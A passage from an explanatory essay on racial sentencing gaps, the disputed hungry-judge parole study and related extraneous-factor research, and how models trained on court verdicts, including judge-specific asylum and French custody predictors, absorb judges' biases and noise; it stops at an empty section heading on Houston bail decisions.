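Rehavi and Starr found almost the reverse, with no unexplained gap in who went to prison but a clear gap in the length of their terms. The results probably differ partly because the Commission holds mandatory minimums constant, which removes much of the prosecutors' effect on the length of a term. That doesn't explain the gap in probation, though. The Commission's data are also more recent, include drug and immigration cases, and cover only people who were convicted. Any of these differences might explain the gap, but no study here separates them.

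The Commission's previous report, for 2012 to 2016, put the gap between Black and white men at 19.1%. The fall to 13.4% may partly reflect a change in method, because the Commission added six variables to its statistical model and revised four others between the two reports. One added variable, whether the defendant had a violent past, probably made little difference. When the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2017) tried adding it for one year's cases, the gap only fell from 20.7% to 20.4%. The other changes could have mattered more. Without running the old model on the new cases, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from changes in sentencing.

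Earlier, the racial gap seems to have been growing. In *Federal Sentencing Disparity* (2015), a working paper for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, Rhodes, Kling and colleagues found that the gap among men grew between 2005 and 2012. They warn that their evidence can't show whether racial bias caused the increase.

### Choosing what to hold constant

Rhodes and colleagues divide the research into studies that start from the facts used to calculate the guideline sentence and studies that start from the facts known when the prosecution began. They note that the two kinds answer different questions. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) objects to the first kind because it leaves out any disparity from charging, plea bargaining and fact-finding.

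Controlling for a factor can hide a judge's prejudice if the judge assesses that factor. Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant, in *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing*, give the example of remorse. A judge may properly reduce a sentence because the defendant is sorry, so researchers would like to compare equally remorseful defendants. But the judge decides whether the remorse is genuine, and a prejudiced judge may believe one group less often. Controlling for the judge's assessment hides that prejudice, while leaving remorse out risks mistaking a real difference in remorse for prejudice. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that no single estimate can avoid both errors, and recommend reporting the range of results from different choices of controls.

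One study analysed 72,943 federal drug trafficking cases from 2020 to 2023. Five of its controls depended partly on officials' decisions: the final offence level, the final criminal history category, detention before trial, credit for helping prosecutors, and the court district. The study repeated the analysis with 31 combinations of these five controls. In 95% of the results, Black defendants' sentences were between 4% and 12% longer than white defendants'. For Hispanic defendants, the range was from 18% shorter to 18% longer.

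The data don't show whether federal courts treat Hispanic drug defendants more harshly or more leniently than white ones. A researcher could get either answer by choosing controls that other researchers would consider reasonable. The result for Black defendants is much more robust, but it holds only if their cases aren't more serious in ways the data leave out, such as the amount of drugs. Rehavi and Starr found no racial difference in the amounts seized from comparable arrestees, but the last reliable figures were from 2001 to 2003.

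### Comparing judges with each other

Randomly assigning cases to judges gets around part of this difficulty by making their caseloads comparable. The racial gap in one judge's sentences may reflect differences between the cases, but those differences should be about the same for other judges in the same court. If one judge's gap is larger than another's by more than chance would explain, the judges must be responding differently to similar caseloads.

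Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, compared judges in felony cases that began between 1995 and 2001 in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. A computer picked the judge for each case. Prison or jail sentences went to 51% of Black defendants and 38% of white defendants. When judges were ranked by the size of this gap, it was 18 percentage points wider at the 90th percentile than at the 10th. The researchers simulated how much judges would appear to differ if race affected all their decisions equally. They found that chance could not explain how much the racial gap in incarceration varied between judges, but could explain the variation for sentence length.

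Some of the variation may come from how judges treat different crimes. A judge who is hard on drug offences will have a larger racial gap if more of the Black defendants face drug charges. Abrams and colleagues found signs of this, but they also found that racial gaps differed between judges when they looked only at other crimes.

Their method can't identify which judges are biased. The judge with the widest gap might be too harsh on Black defendants, or the one with the narrowest might be too harsh on white defendants. It also misses any bias that judges share. If every judge were 10 percentage points more likely to imprison a Black defendant than an identical white one, the judges' gaps would all be the same size and the test would not detect the bias.

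Cohen and Yang (2018), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, used random assignment to compare federal judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents. They linked more than 500,000 defendants from 1999 to 2015 to about 1,400 judges. The sentencing gap between Black defendants and similar defendants of other races was 3.0 months larger among Republican appointees than among Democratic appointees in the same court. The gap in favor of women over men was also 2.0 months larger among Republican appointees.

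Cohen and Yang put these differences at 65% of the overall racial gap and 17% of the overall sex gap, which implies overall gaps of about 4.6 months by race and 12 months by sex. The judges' own race, sex or experience as prosecutors didn't fully explain the differences. Again, the comparison doesn't show which group of judges was closer to the right sentences.

After *Booker* made the Guidelines advisory, the difference between Republican and Democratic appointees' racial sentencing gaps doubled, to 4.7 months. The increase came from Democratic appointees, who reduced their sentences for Black defendants relative to other defendants. Republican appointees' gap did not grow.

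Researchers disagree about whether *Booker* widened the overall racial gap. In *Free at Last?* (2015), Yang found that the gap grew by almost two months after the decision. The gap was also larger among judges appointed after *Booker*, and prosecutors responded to the ruling by charging Black defendants with offenses that carried longer mandatory minimums. Starr and Rehavi looked for a sudden change at the time of the decision, to separate its effect from existing trends, and found no evidence that it had increased the gap. Their method could easily miss a slow change, such as the arrival of new judges, and Yang's would make it hard to tell whether *Booker* had caused one.

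*In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash et al., 2021) examined more than 5 million criminal cases to test whether defendants did better before a judge of their own sex or religion. The average effect was very close to zero, and the sample was large enough to rule out effects of the size that several smaller studies had found elsewhere. This is strong evidence against judges favouring their own group, but it reveals little about biases common to all judges. If Hindu and Muslim judges were equally harsh on Muslim defendants, the effect would also be zero.

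### How small is a small effect?

Recent reviews that pool many studies find small racial gaps. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2025), in *What is the external validity of sentencing research?*, combined 163 estimates, most of them from the United States. They found that minority defendants received prison sentences 2 to 3% longer, and that women's sentences were 13% shorter than men's. The racial gap was similar across jurisdictions, but the sex gap varied a lot and disappeared in some places.

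When a study reported several results, the review used the one that held the most legal factors constant. This guards against mistaking a difference in crimes for bias, but it also excludes any bias in those factors from the estimate. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues criticise this practice in their paper on controls. The review also covers only the length of prison sentences and treats all minorities as one group. It is good evidence that judges' last decision, by itself, adds little to the racial gap in sentence length.

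Ferguson and Smith go further in *Race, class, and criminal adjudication* and question whether the US system is as biased as people assume. They pooled 51 studies and could not reliably detect racial bias for violent or property crime. For all crimes together, the correlation between being Black rather than white and receiving a harsher outcome was 0.054. A sympathetic article in City Journal, a conservative US magazine, reports that the better studies tended to find less bias, which supports the sceptics. It also acknowledges that bias earlier in the process can distort which cases reach sentencing.

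Sentences vary so much for other reasons that even large gaps produce low correlations, so a correlation of 0.054 is not necessarily negligible. In Rehavi and Starr's data, Black men's sentences were 70% longer before any adjustment, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.18. Their adjusted gap of 6.9 months corresponds to about 0.05. The two sides may therefore disagree less about the size of the gap than about whether seven months in prison is a small effect.

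They also disagree about what it means to explain a gap. According to *Federal Criminal Sentencing* (2023), Black defendants' sentences are about 19 months longer on average, and demographic factors and elements of the guidelines account for nearly 17 of those months. These figures fit two readings equally well. A sceptic would say that only the remaining 2 months or so are a concern. The study treats the 17 months as evidence of the system's disparate impact, meaning that rules which don't mention race fall more heavily on one group.

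### Disparities that the law allows

In 1978 Warren McCleskey, a Black man, took part in the robbery of an Atlanta furniture shop during which a white police officer was shot dead. A jury convicted him of the murder and sentenced him to death. On appeal, his lawyers relied on a study by David Baldus, Charles Pulaski and George Woodworth of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases. In those cases, defendants received the death penalty 11% of the time when the victim was white and 1% of the time when the victim was Black. After the researchers adjusted for 39 non-racial factors, the odds of a death sentence were still 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

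In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that the study was statistically sound but upheld the death sentence by five votes to four. To show a violation of equal protection, McCleskey had to prove that someone had acted with a discriminatory purpose in his own case, and a statewide pattern was not enough. The majority also worried that accepting his argument would open every kind of sentence to similar challenges. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called this "a fear of too much justice". Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the majority opinion, told his biographer after retiring that he would change his vote.

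An AI that had learned US constitutional doctrine correctly would classify McCleskey's sentence as lawful. The sentence could be lawful even if race had influenced Georgia's death sentences, which the Court never ruled out. The law also varies by state. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use statistical evidence of racial disparities to challenge their convictions and sentences.

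A law can also produce a disparity when judges apply it correctly. In 1986 Congress set a five-year mandatory minimum for trafficking 500 grams of powder cocaine or 5 grams of crack, a smokable form of the same drug. Supporters of this 100-to-1 ratio argued that crack was more addictive and caused more violence. For years, about four in five federal crack defendants were Black, a much higher share than among powder defendants. A judge who followed the statute exactly, without knowing any defendant's race, would still have given Black cocaine dealers longer sentences on average for the same weight of drugs.

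Federal appeals courts repeatedly upheld the ratio. *Kimbrough* let judges depart from the crack guideline, but they still had to impose the statutory minimum. In 2010 Congress raised the crack threshold to 28 grams, cutting the ratio to about 18 to 1. Rehavi and Starr report that when the Sentencing Commission applied the change to people already in prison, it shortened 7,381 sentences.

Many studies of sentencing would miss this disparity because they compare crack defendants with other crack defendants. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues, for example, hold the type of drug constant. This control makes sense for detecting prejudice in officials, but it takes the legal distinction between the drugs as given.

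### What a model would treat as fact

In the burglary example, a model trained on the 200 sentences, with the charge as an input, would learn to predict 78 months for men charged with the gun and 18 for the rest, regardless of race. If an auditor changed the defendant's race and reran the model, as Rosen and Culotta did with theirs, the prediction would stay the same. But the average prediction would still be 24 months for group 1 and 30 for group 2, as in court, and deleting race from the training data would not change that.

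In real records, criminal history can affect a sentence more than race does. In Rehavi and Starr's analysis, with the other factors in the fourth row of the table held constant, men in criminal history category 4 received sentences about 13.5 months longer than men in category 3. That difference is almost twice the 6.9-month gap between Black and white men. A model trained on these records would add those 13.5 months even if heavier policing led to the conviction that moved a man up a category.

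The recorded description of the crime may also be biased. About 97% of federal convictions come from guilty pleas, and the two sides often agree on facts such as whether the defendant carried a weapon. Rehavi and Starr cite surveys in which most federal judges said they typically accepted the agreed version. Training data might therefore list "no weapon" as a fact about the crime when it was only something the two sides agreed to in a plea bargain. If prosecutors offer such bargains more readily to one group, the difference in bargaining will appear in the data as a difference in conduct.

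A developer could leave out the charge and give the model only what happened at the burglary. Every man in the example would then have the same inputs, so the model would predict 27 months for all of them and the gap would close. That is fair because all 200 men in the example had a gun. But if only 10 men in group 1 and 20 in group 2 had been armed, and prosecutors had charged all 30 with having a gun, the court records would show the same charges and sentences. Predicting 27 months for everyone would then be too high for the unarmed men and far too low for the armed ones. To tell the two situations apart, the developer needs evidence about the guns that doesn't come from the charges.

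## The hungry-judge study and other claims about irrelevant influences

Some researchers argue that judges' decisions depend partly on extraneous factors, which are circumstances with no legal bearing on the case, such as how long ago the judge last ate. Unlike a defendant's charges and criminal record, these factors do not appear in the court file. Two judges can disagree about a sentence and both be within the law, but a late lunch does not justify a longer sentence. If these influences are real, they are a source of occasion noise.

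### Fifty days on two parole boards

The best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which studied 1,112 rulings that eight judges in Israel made over fifty days. The judges led two parole boards that handled about 40% of the country's parole requests, with advice from a criminologist and a social worker. Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and the rest wanted a change in their conditions, such as a move to another prison. Each judge decided 14 to 35 cases a day, in about six minutes each, and learned the details of a case only when the prisoner came in.

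The judges took two food breaks a day, a late-morning snack and lunch, which split the day into three sessions. In each session, the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero, then returned to about 65% after the break. All eight judges ruled for prisoners more often at the start of a session than at the end. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, previous imprisonments and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to.

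The result is less stark than it sounds, because almost half of the "unfavourable" rulings were postponements, usually for about a month, and few sessions lasted long enough to reach the late positions where the rate of favourable rulings approached zero. Danziger and colleagues note that the rate falls by about 45 percentage points over the first 80% of cases in each session.

The researchers speculated that the cause was mental depletion. On this theory, making decisions uses up a limited mental resource, and a tired judge takes the easier option, which here means leaving the prisoner in prison. Refusing probably was easier, since favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and needed nearly twice as many written words. But the researchers didn't measure tiredness, hunger or mood, and the judges rested while they ate, so the data can't separate the effect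 of food from that of rest.

### The order of the cases

The comparison is valid only if the prisoners who came late in a session had cases as strong as those who came early. Danziger and colleagues wrote that the order depended, with rare exceptions, on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers couldn't follow the hearings from their waiting room, and when surveyed, neither they nor the board members thought the order mattered.

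Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges' decisions at Cornell, thought the result was too neat. In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), he said he suspected the judges had ordered their cases without the researchers realizing it, and he wanted to see the effect in another group of judges. Jonathan Levav, who co-wrote the study, replied that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed the order was arbitrary.

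Later that year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard published a critical reply after interviewing people who took part in the hearings and collecting their own data. They learned that a board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually came at the end of a session (Chatziathanasiou, 2022, *Beware the Lure of Narratives*). These prisoners accounted for about a third of the cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented the strongest cases first.

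Legal representation can't explain the whole drop in prisoners' success rates. Prisoners with lawyers succeeded 35% of the time and those without succeeded 15% of the time, so even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and every late one didn't, the rate would fall by only 20 points.

Danziger and colleagues replied that case order and meal breaks still predicted the rulings after they controlled for legal representation. They said that few lawyers had enough clients on one day to affect the results, and that the prison a prisoner came from did not determine the order, although they had data on this for only five of the fifty days. They did not report how much smaller the effect became when they controlled for lawyers. Chatziathanasiou considers this a serious gap, which seems right because the dispute was largely about that number.

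### A simulated judge who never tires

The same pattern can appear even if the cases come in random order and the judge makes no mistakes. Glöckner (2016) showed this with a simulation in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*. He generated 10,000 cases and marked 36% of them as deserving a favourable ruling, the same share as in the Israeli data. Favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones took 5.21, with random variation around each average. The simulated judge worked for up to 60 minutes at a time. If the next case would run past that limit, the judge took a break and heard that case first in the next session.

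When five minutes remain in a simulated session, 12% of favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Out of 1,000 cases, 360 are favourable and 640 are not, so about 43 favourable and 294 unfavourable cases would fit. Only 13% of the cases the judge could still hear are favourable. The cases that don't fit are more often favourable, and they go to the start of the next session. The favourable share therefore starts each session at about 45% and falls almost to zero, even though the time of day doesn't change the result of any case.

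This judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about it in advance, while Glöckner thinks superficial clues, such as the amount of paper or the presence of a lawyer, might have been enough. He also simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops once a case has run past the time limit. The last case in a session is then more likely to be a long, favourable one. Danziger and colleagues left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their graph. When Glöckner left these cases out too and made each simulated ruling slightly resemble the one before, the favourable share fell by about 15 points.

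He acknowledges that his account doesn't fit everything. The real judges started at 65%, not 45%, even first thing in the morning, when they were unlikely to have a case left over from the day before. He estimates that time management explains between 15 and 45 percentage points of the fall.

### How large an effect is plausible

Daniël Lakens, an experimental psychologist, argues in an essay reprinted by Nautilus that psychologists should dismiss the finding without looking for the flaw. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to a difference of about two standard deviations, roughly the difference in height between Dutch men and women. Lakens writes that if hunger affected the mind that strongly, everyone would already know, and schools wouldn't teach and surgeons wouldn't operate before lunch.

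Glöckner cites a depletion experiment that 23 laboratories repeated with 2,142 participants. They found an effect of 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Judges who decide real cases all morning may tire more than students in an experiment, but the effect on them is probably not fifty times as large.

This is a good argument against fatigue causing the whole fall, but a much weaker one against fatigue causing part of it, and later data from the same boards show a smaller fall. Levav and Avnaim-Pesso returned to the subject with two other researchers in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier et al., 2025), which analysed 804 new rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. The share of prisoners who got parole fell from about 60% early in a session to about 30% late in it. By Lakens's conversion, that is an effect of about 0.7, which is large but not absurd.

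### What the newer data show

Meier and colleagues confirm part of the critics' account. Prisoners with a lawyer were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole, with other recorded factors held constant, and the first three cases in a session were more likely to involve a lawyer. But even after the researchers adjusted for legal representation, the chance of parole fell by about 1.4 points with each later place in the session. The decline also appeared when they analyzed prisoners with and without lawyers separately.

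They also tested Glöckner's explanation. If judges put off long cases until after the break, cases should be longer at the start of a session, but case length barely varied with position in the session. Leaving out the last three cases of each session reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

It is still uncertain whether the cases were heard in random order. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service set the order at random, with occasional changes when vans or lawyers were late. According to the 2011 paper, however, the order depended on when lawyers arrived. About 60% of the prisoners in the new data had no lawyer.

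The researchers also found that prisoners were about 0.9 points more likely to return to prison after release for each place later they came. They conclude that refusing parole increases reoffending. But the later prisoners could also have been worse risks in ways that the judges could see and the data don't record, which would have made it reasonable to refuse more of them. Meier and colleagues calculate that such hidden differences would need to be more than three times as important as the recorded ones to explain the results. That makes this explanation less likely, but the recorded factors are only rough summaries of what judges heard.

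Even if position has a real effect, depletion may not be the reason. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) examined the original data in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*. If granting parole takes more effort than refusing it, a judge who has just granted it should be more tired and more likely to refuse the next prisoner. According to Meier and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of the paper, a favourable ruling is instead more likely after another favourable one. They see the same pattern in their own data. Judges may have generous and strict spells, or similar cases may arrive together.

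A much larger study later covered Rachlinski's other group of judges. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) analysed 96,318 first court appearances before 41 judges in a large US city. At these hearings, the judge decides whether to release the defendant without conditions until the next hearing. Release rates fell substantially during a shift, but mostly because the cases changed. After the researchers adjusted for the charge, criminal record and many other factors, rates still fell by about 6 points in the hours before lunch and again before dinner. They did not recover after either meal, and they stayed flat for the rest of the shift. How often judges granted the prosecutor's request didn't depend on the time or on breaks.

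Smaller studies are just as mixed. *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) found that judges in Arkansas traffic courts dismissed fewer charges late in a session at first hearings, but not at trials. *Tired Judges*, a study of 284 bail hearings in New Jersey, found that fatigue affected the bail amounts judges set. Meier and colleagues mention a study of asylum judges in which earlier applicants did worse.

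Together, these results make it plausible that judges in some courts become slightly harsher during a long session, but they give little reason to think that food contributes to the change.

### Runs of cases, heat, sleep, football and fasting

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely, as when a roulette player bets on red after black has come up several times. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue reported in 2016 that US asylum judges behave as if they believed this. A judge who had just granted asylum was up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject the next applicant. The researchers found similar patterns among loan officers and baseball umpires. The Israeli parole data show the opposite effect, so there is no general rule about how one ruling affects the next.

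The claim about heat has fared much worse. *Temperature and Decisions* (Heyes and Saberian, 2019) found that US immigration judges made 6.55% fewer decisions in favour of applicants when the outdoor temperature was 10°F higher, even though they work in air-conditioned buildings. *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"* (Spamann, 2022) traced this result to coding errors, data errors and the choice of sample. Correcting the errors cut the estimate by two thirds and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extending the data from the original five years to 1990–2019 reversed its sign. Spamann also found no effect of temperature on federal criminal sentences.

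Heyes and Saberian (2022) acknowledged errors in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"* but maintained that their main results were "qualitatively unchanged". Roodman (2025) reviewed the exchange in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* and sided with Spamann. The original result does return if Chinese applicants are excluded on the grounds that a special law gave judges less discretion over them. But judges' grant rates varied as widely for Chinese applicants as for everyone else, so there is little reason to exclude them.

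A 2017 study of lost sleep was also challenged. Kyoungmin Cho, Christopher Barnes and Cristiano Guanara found that federal judges gave longer sentences on the Monday after clocks go forward in spring. In a comment the next year, Holger Spamann reported that the result depended on how the study had transformed and restricted the data, and that a better analysis of the same period, 1992–2003, showed no significant effect. From 2004 to 2016, sentences on those Mondays were shorter on average.

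Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan studied juvenile courts in Louisiana and found that judges gave longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team lost a game it was expected to win. The extra time fell mainly on Black defendants. Using betting odds to identify the unexpected losses makes the design more careful, but the study covers only one team and one state.

Fasting during Ramadan is the closest thing to a direct test of hunger, and the result is the opposite of what the hungry-judge study would predict. Sultan Mehmood, Avner Seror and Daniel Chen used about half a million cases from Pakistan and India to compare Ramadans with longer and shorter daily fasts. Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the fast was longer. Fasting is also a religious practice that encourages mercy, so the study can't isolate the effect of hunger.

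I think the gambler's fallacy is the best supported of these claims, because the effect is modest and appears in three unrelated professions. The Ramadan study is large but needs an independent check, and the football result needs to be tested in a second setting. I would not rely on the findings about heat or lost sleep. Chatziathanasiou is wary of this whole line of research and thinks some of it is done mainly to get sensational results. Researchers can test any number of irrelevant circumstances against the same court records, and some will appear to matter by chance.

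### What a model would learn from tired judges

If hunger or fatigue does make judges harsher, a model trained without hearing times can't learn when they are harsh. Suppose identical prisoners have a 60% chance of parole early in a session and a 30% chance late in it, and half are heard at each time. The model would predict 45% for all of them. This removes the noise caused by hearing times, but if a fresh judge's decisions are the right standard, the prediction is 15 points too low for everyone. If parole required a prediction of at least 50%, all of these prisoners would be denied it, including those heard early, who had a 60% chance with a judge.

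An irrelevant influence can also create a bias between groups that averaging doesn't remove. Suppose, as in Louisiana, that a football loss lengthens sentences only for Black defendants, by 30 days in one week out of ten. A model that knows the defendant's race but not the football results would add 3 days to every Black defendant's sentence.

These influences probably matter most in close cases. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* argues that irrelevant factors have more influence when a judge has weak preferences about the legally relevant ones. Where the facts clearly favour one side, the time of day should make little difference to the verdict an AI is trained on.

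If the critics are right, the model would learn that prisoners with lawyers succeed more often, and averaging wouldn't remove that pattern. At the success rates that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard found, it would predict a 35% chance of success for a prisoner with a lawyer and 15% for one without. Some of that gap may be legitimate, if prisoners with stronger cases are more likely to get lawyers. But lawyers may also bring out facts that the board would otherwise miss. A prisoner who lost for lack of a lawyer then looks in the training data like one who deserved to lose. Removing legal representation from the model's inputs wouldn't restore the missing facts.

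A developer who believed in the hunger effect might try to correct for it by including each case's place in the session in the training data, then having the model predict every outcome as if the case were heard first. Hemrajani and Hobert point out that most US courts don't keep the time-stamped records this would need. Even where those records exist, the correction could make predictions less accurate. In Glöckner's simulation, every decision is correct, and the judge grants 36% of requests overall but about 45% of those heard first. A model that treated every case as the first would predict an average grant rate of about 45%, which is 9 points too high. The developer would therefore need to know why later requests are denied more often before deciding whether to make the correction.

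The hungry-judge study is now a standard argument for using AI in courts. Chatziathanasiou quotes the economist Jennifer Doleac, who in 2017 answered worries about biased algorithms by saying that judges' decisions depend on whether they are hungry. He objects that doubtful evidence makes courts look worse than they are, so almost any automated replacement looks like an improvement. Had Israel handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, he writes, it would have created new risks without fixing an existing problem. He also worries about public trust, and notes that far-right populists in Germany have cited hungry judges when demanding less money for the judiciary.

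His conclusion that there is no hungry-judge effect now looks too strong, given the 2025 data, but his warning doesn't depend on it. An AI trained on verdicts doesn't get hungry, which is the usual argument for using machines. But its labels come from the same judges and include their refusals in late cases, whatever caused them.

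## Prediction models that learn which judge decided

The choice of judge can change a decision far more than the time of day seems to. The best-known evidence comes from US asylum cases, in which people ask to stay because they fear persecution at home. The legal test is the same nationwide, but the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same court. Nationally, female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%.

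TRAC's older table, *Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions*, covers 36 judges in New York who decided 44,657 cases. One denied 9.5% of applications and another denied 91.6%. In Atlanta, each of the four judges denied between 79.2% and 82.5%.

Some of these gaps could arise because judges see applicants from different countries. TRAC's *Nationality and Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions* therefore compares judges in the same court who heard applicants of the same nationality. Among 34 New York judges who heard Chinese applicants, denial rates still ranged from 7.3% to 92.8%. A typical pair of judges differed by less than that, but the judges averaged about 700 decisions each, so chance can explain little of the gap.

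### Predicting asylum decisions

In *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, Chen and Eagel analysed 492,903 hearings before 441 judges between 1981 and 2013. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the case. For each decision, the model could use only data from before the decision was made. By 2013 it classified 82% of cases correctly.

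In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun, Şirin and Chen could predict a case's final outcome with about 80% accuracy on the day it opened, from the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality alone.

According to *Machine Prediction of Appeal Success in US Asylum Courts*, a set of slides on the research, only about a third of the model's predictive power came from the case, the news and the court. The rest came mainly from trends over time and characteristics of the judge.

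Some of those trends have good legal reasons. According to the slides, accuracy dipped in the mid-2000s, and 40% of the misclassified cases came from Congolese applicants in one New York court. The Second Congo War had ended in 2003. Presumably the model had learned from wartime decisions and kept basing its predictions on them after conditions had changed.

The results also don't prove that judges ignore the merits. Immigration court records list an applicant's nationality but not the testimony, and many asylum cases depend on whether the judge believes that testimony. A model can't give weight to evidence missing from its data, but the data identify the judge exactly.

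Suppose the two extreme New York judges hear equal numbers of similar applicants. A model given only the judge's name, and no information about the applicants, can predict that the more lenient judge will grant every claim and the other will deny every claim. It will be right 91% of the time. Without the name, its best rule is to predict denial for everyone, which is right 51% of the time.

*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes a newer asylum study by Claire Barale, Michael Rovatsos and Nehal Bhuta that had the same problem. In their models, the hearing date and the judge's identity predicted outcomes better than the grounds for persecution or the judge's assessment of credibility. When they kept only three judges with very high grant rates and three with very low ones, the model's F1 score rose from 89.8% to 93.8%. Some rise was almost certain, because choosing judges with extreme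 grant rates makes their names more informative.

### When the bench changes

Suppose the lenient New York judge leaves, and the replacement decides cases as the harsh judge does. The denial rate rises from 51% to 92%, although neither the law nor the applicants have changed. A model without judges' names would estimate each applicant's chance of asylum at 49% if trained on decisions from before the change, and at 8% if trained on decisions from after it.

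The US government can make such a change quickly in immigration courts, because immigration judges work for the Justice Department and lack the job security of federal trial judges. In 2025 the department dismissed dozens of them, and the Pentagon approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary judges. A model trained on decisions from 2026 would learn from a differently chosen group of judges than one trained on decisions from 2024. A developer would have to choose which group's decisions to imitate, as with sentences from before and after *Booker*.

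### French custody rulings

Zambrano tried to isolate the judge's influence by training separate models on different judges' decisions. The cases are French appeals over where a child should live after the parents separate. The law lists things judges may consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but gives no rule for weighing them.

The data contain 18,937 rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 cases. A language model extracted facts from the judgments, such as what each parent had asked for, any history of abuse, and whether the parents lived near each other. Zambrano trained a model for each of the 13 judges with the most rulings, and a pooled model on 11,975 rulings by all the other judges. Each model predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. The best judge-specific model reached an F1 score of 92.85%, against 82.63% for the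 best pooled model.

F1 measures how well a model predicts one particular outcome, such as shared custody. Precision is the share of the model's shared-custody predictions that were right, and recall is the share of actual shared-custody rulings that it found. Then

$F_1 = \dfrac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$

which is high only if both are high. Zambrano averages the F1 scores for the three outcomes, which is called macro-F1. Shared custody, about a tenth of the rulings, therefore counts as much as custody for the mother, about two thirds.

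The 92.85% is the average of three F1 scores, one for each custody outcome, on 63 test rulings by one judge, whom Zambrano calls Orillon. (France makes it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions, so the study replaced them with dictionary words.) The model correctly predicted all 15 rulings for the father, all 7 for shared custody and 38 of the 41 for the mother. It wrongly predicted shared custody in the other three, so precision for shared custody was 7 out of 10 and recall was 7 out of 7. The F1 was 82.4% for shared custody, 96.2% for the mother and 100% for the father.

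The headline score reflects three mistakes. In a second run, with a different balance of outcomes in the training data, Orillon's model made six mistakes and its score fell to 86.54%. The pooled model did better on Orillon's rulings in that run, scoring 88.59%. The study produced 78 scores for judge-specific models, from 13 judges, three algorithms and two runs. With test sets this small, the best of those scores is probably partly due to luck. The pooled model's 82.63% came from a different algorithm and from 2,376 rulings by other judges.

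Zambrano also reports a better comparison, which tests both kinds of model on the same judge's rulings. With random forests, the judge's own model beat the pooled model for all 13 judges. With each of the other two algorithms, it did so for 9 of the 13. Its average lead was about 5, 3 and 6 points for the three algorithms. These leads are smaller than the 10 points in the headline result but still notable, because the pooled model was trained on 15 to 39 times as many rulings.

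Even that lead may be overstated, because the same family can appear several times. The 13 judges' 6,962 rulings come from only 3,807 cases, and siblings have the same parents and will often go to the same home. Each judge's test set is exactly a fifth of that judge's rulings, rounded up, which suggests that Zambrano split the data by child rather than by family. If so, a judge's own model was often tested on children whose siblings were in its training data. The pooled model's training data included no siblings of these children. Splitting the data by family would remove the problem.

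It is also hard to tell the judge from the court. In several French courts, one judge made most of the rulings in the data:

| Court | All rulings | Rulings by one judge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Denis (Réunion) | 372 | 360 | 97% |
| Besançon | 598 | 549 | 92% |
| Grenoble | 904 | 769 | 85% |
| Chambéry | 518 | 408 | 79% |
| Nancy | 1,072 | 824 | 77% |

A model trained on the rulings of the main judge in Besançon is nearly a model of the whole Besançon court. It may have learned what local lawyers usually ask for or what kinds of dispute reach that court, whereas the pooled model had at most 49 rulings from which to learn the same things.

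Two of the modelled judges sat mainly in Lyon and two mainly in Caen, which allows a partial check. If the models had learned only about the court, one judge's model should predict a colleague's decisions about as well as the colleague's own model does. It did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons across both courts and all three algorithms, which suggests that individual judges have habits a model can learn. But the colleagues' years on the bench only partly overlapped, and any help from siblings would also favour the colleague's own model.

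Much of what all these models learned had little to do with the judge. French courts are not allowed to go beyond what the parties request. When Zambrano removed the parents' requests and the child's wishes from the inputs, the pooled random forest's F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.61. Removing everything about abuse, neglect, addiction and fitness as a parent made almost no difference. One reason may be that abuse is rare in the data, with reports of abuse by the father in 6.9% of rulings and by the mother in 2.1%. A model can therefore score well on average while handling those cases badly.

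### Houston bail decisions

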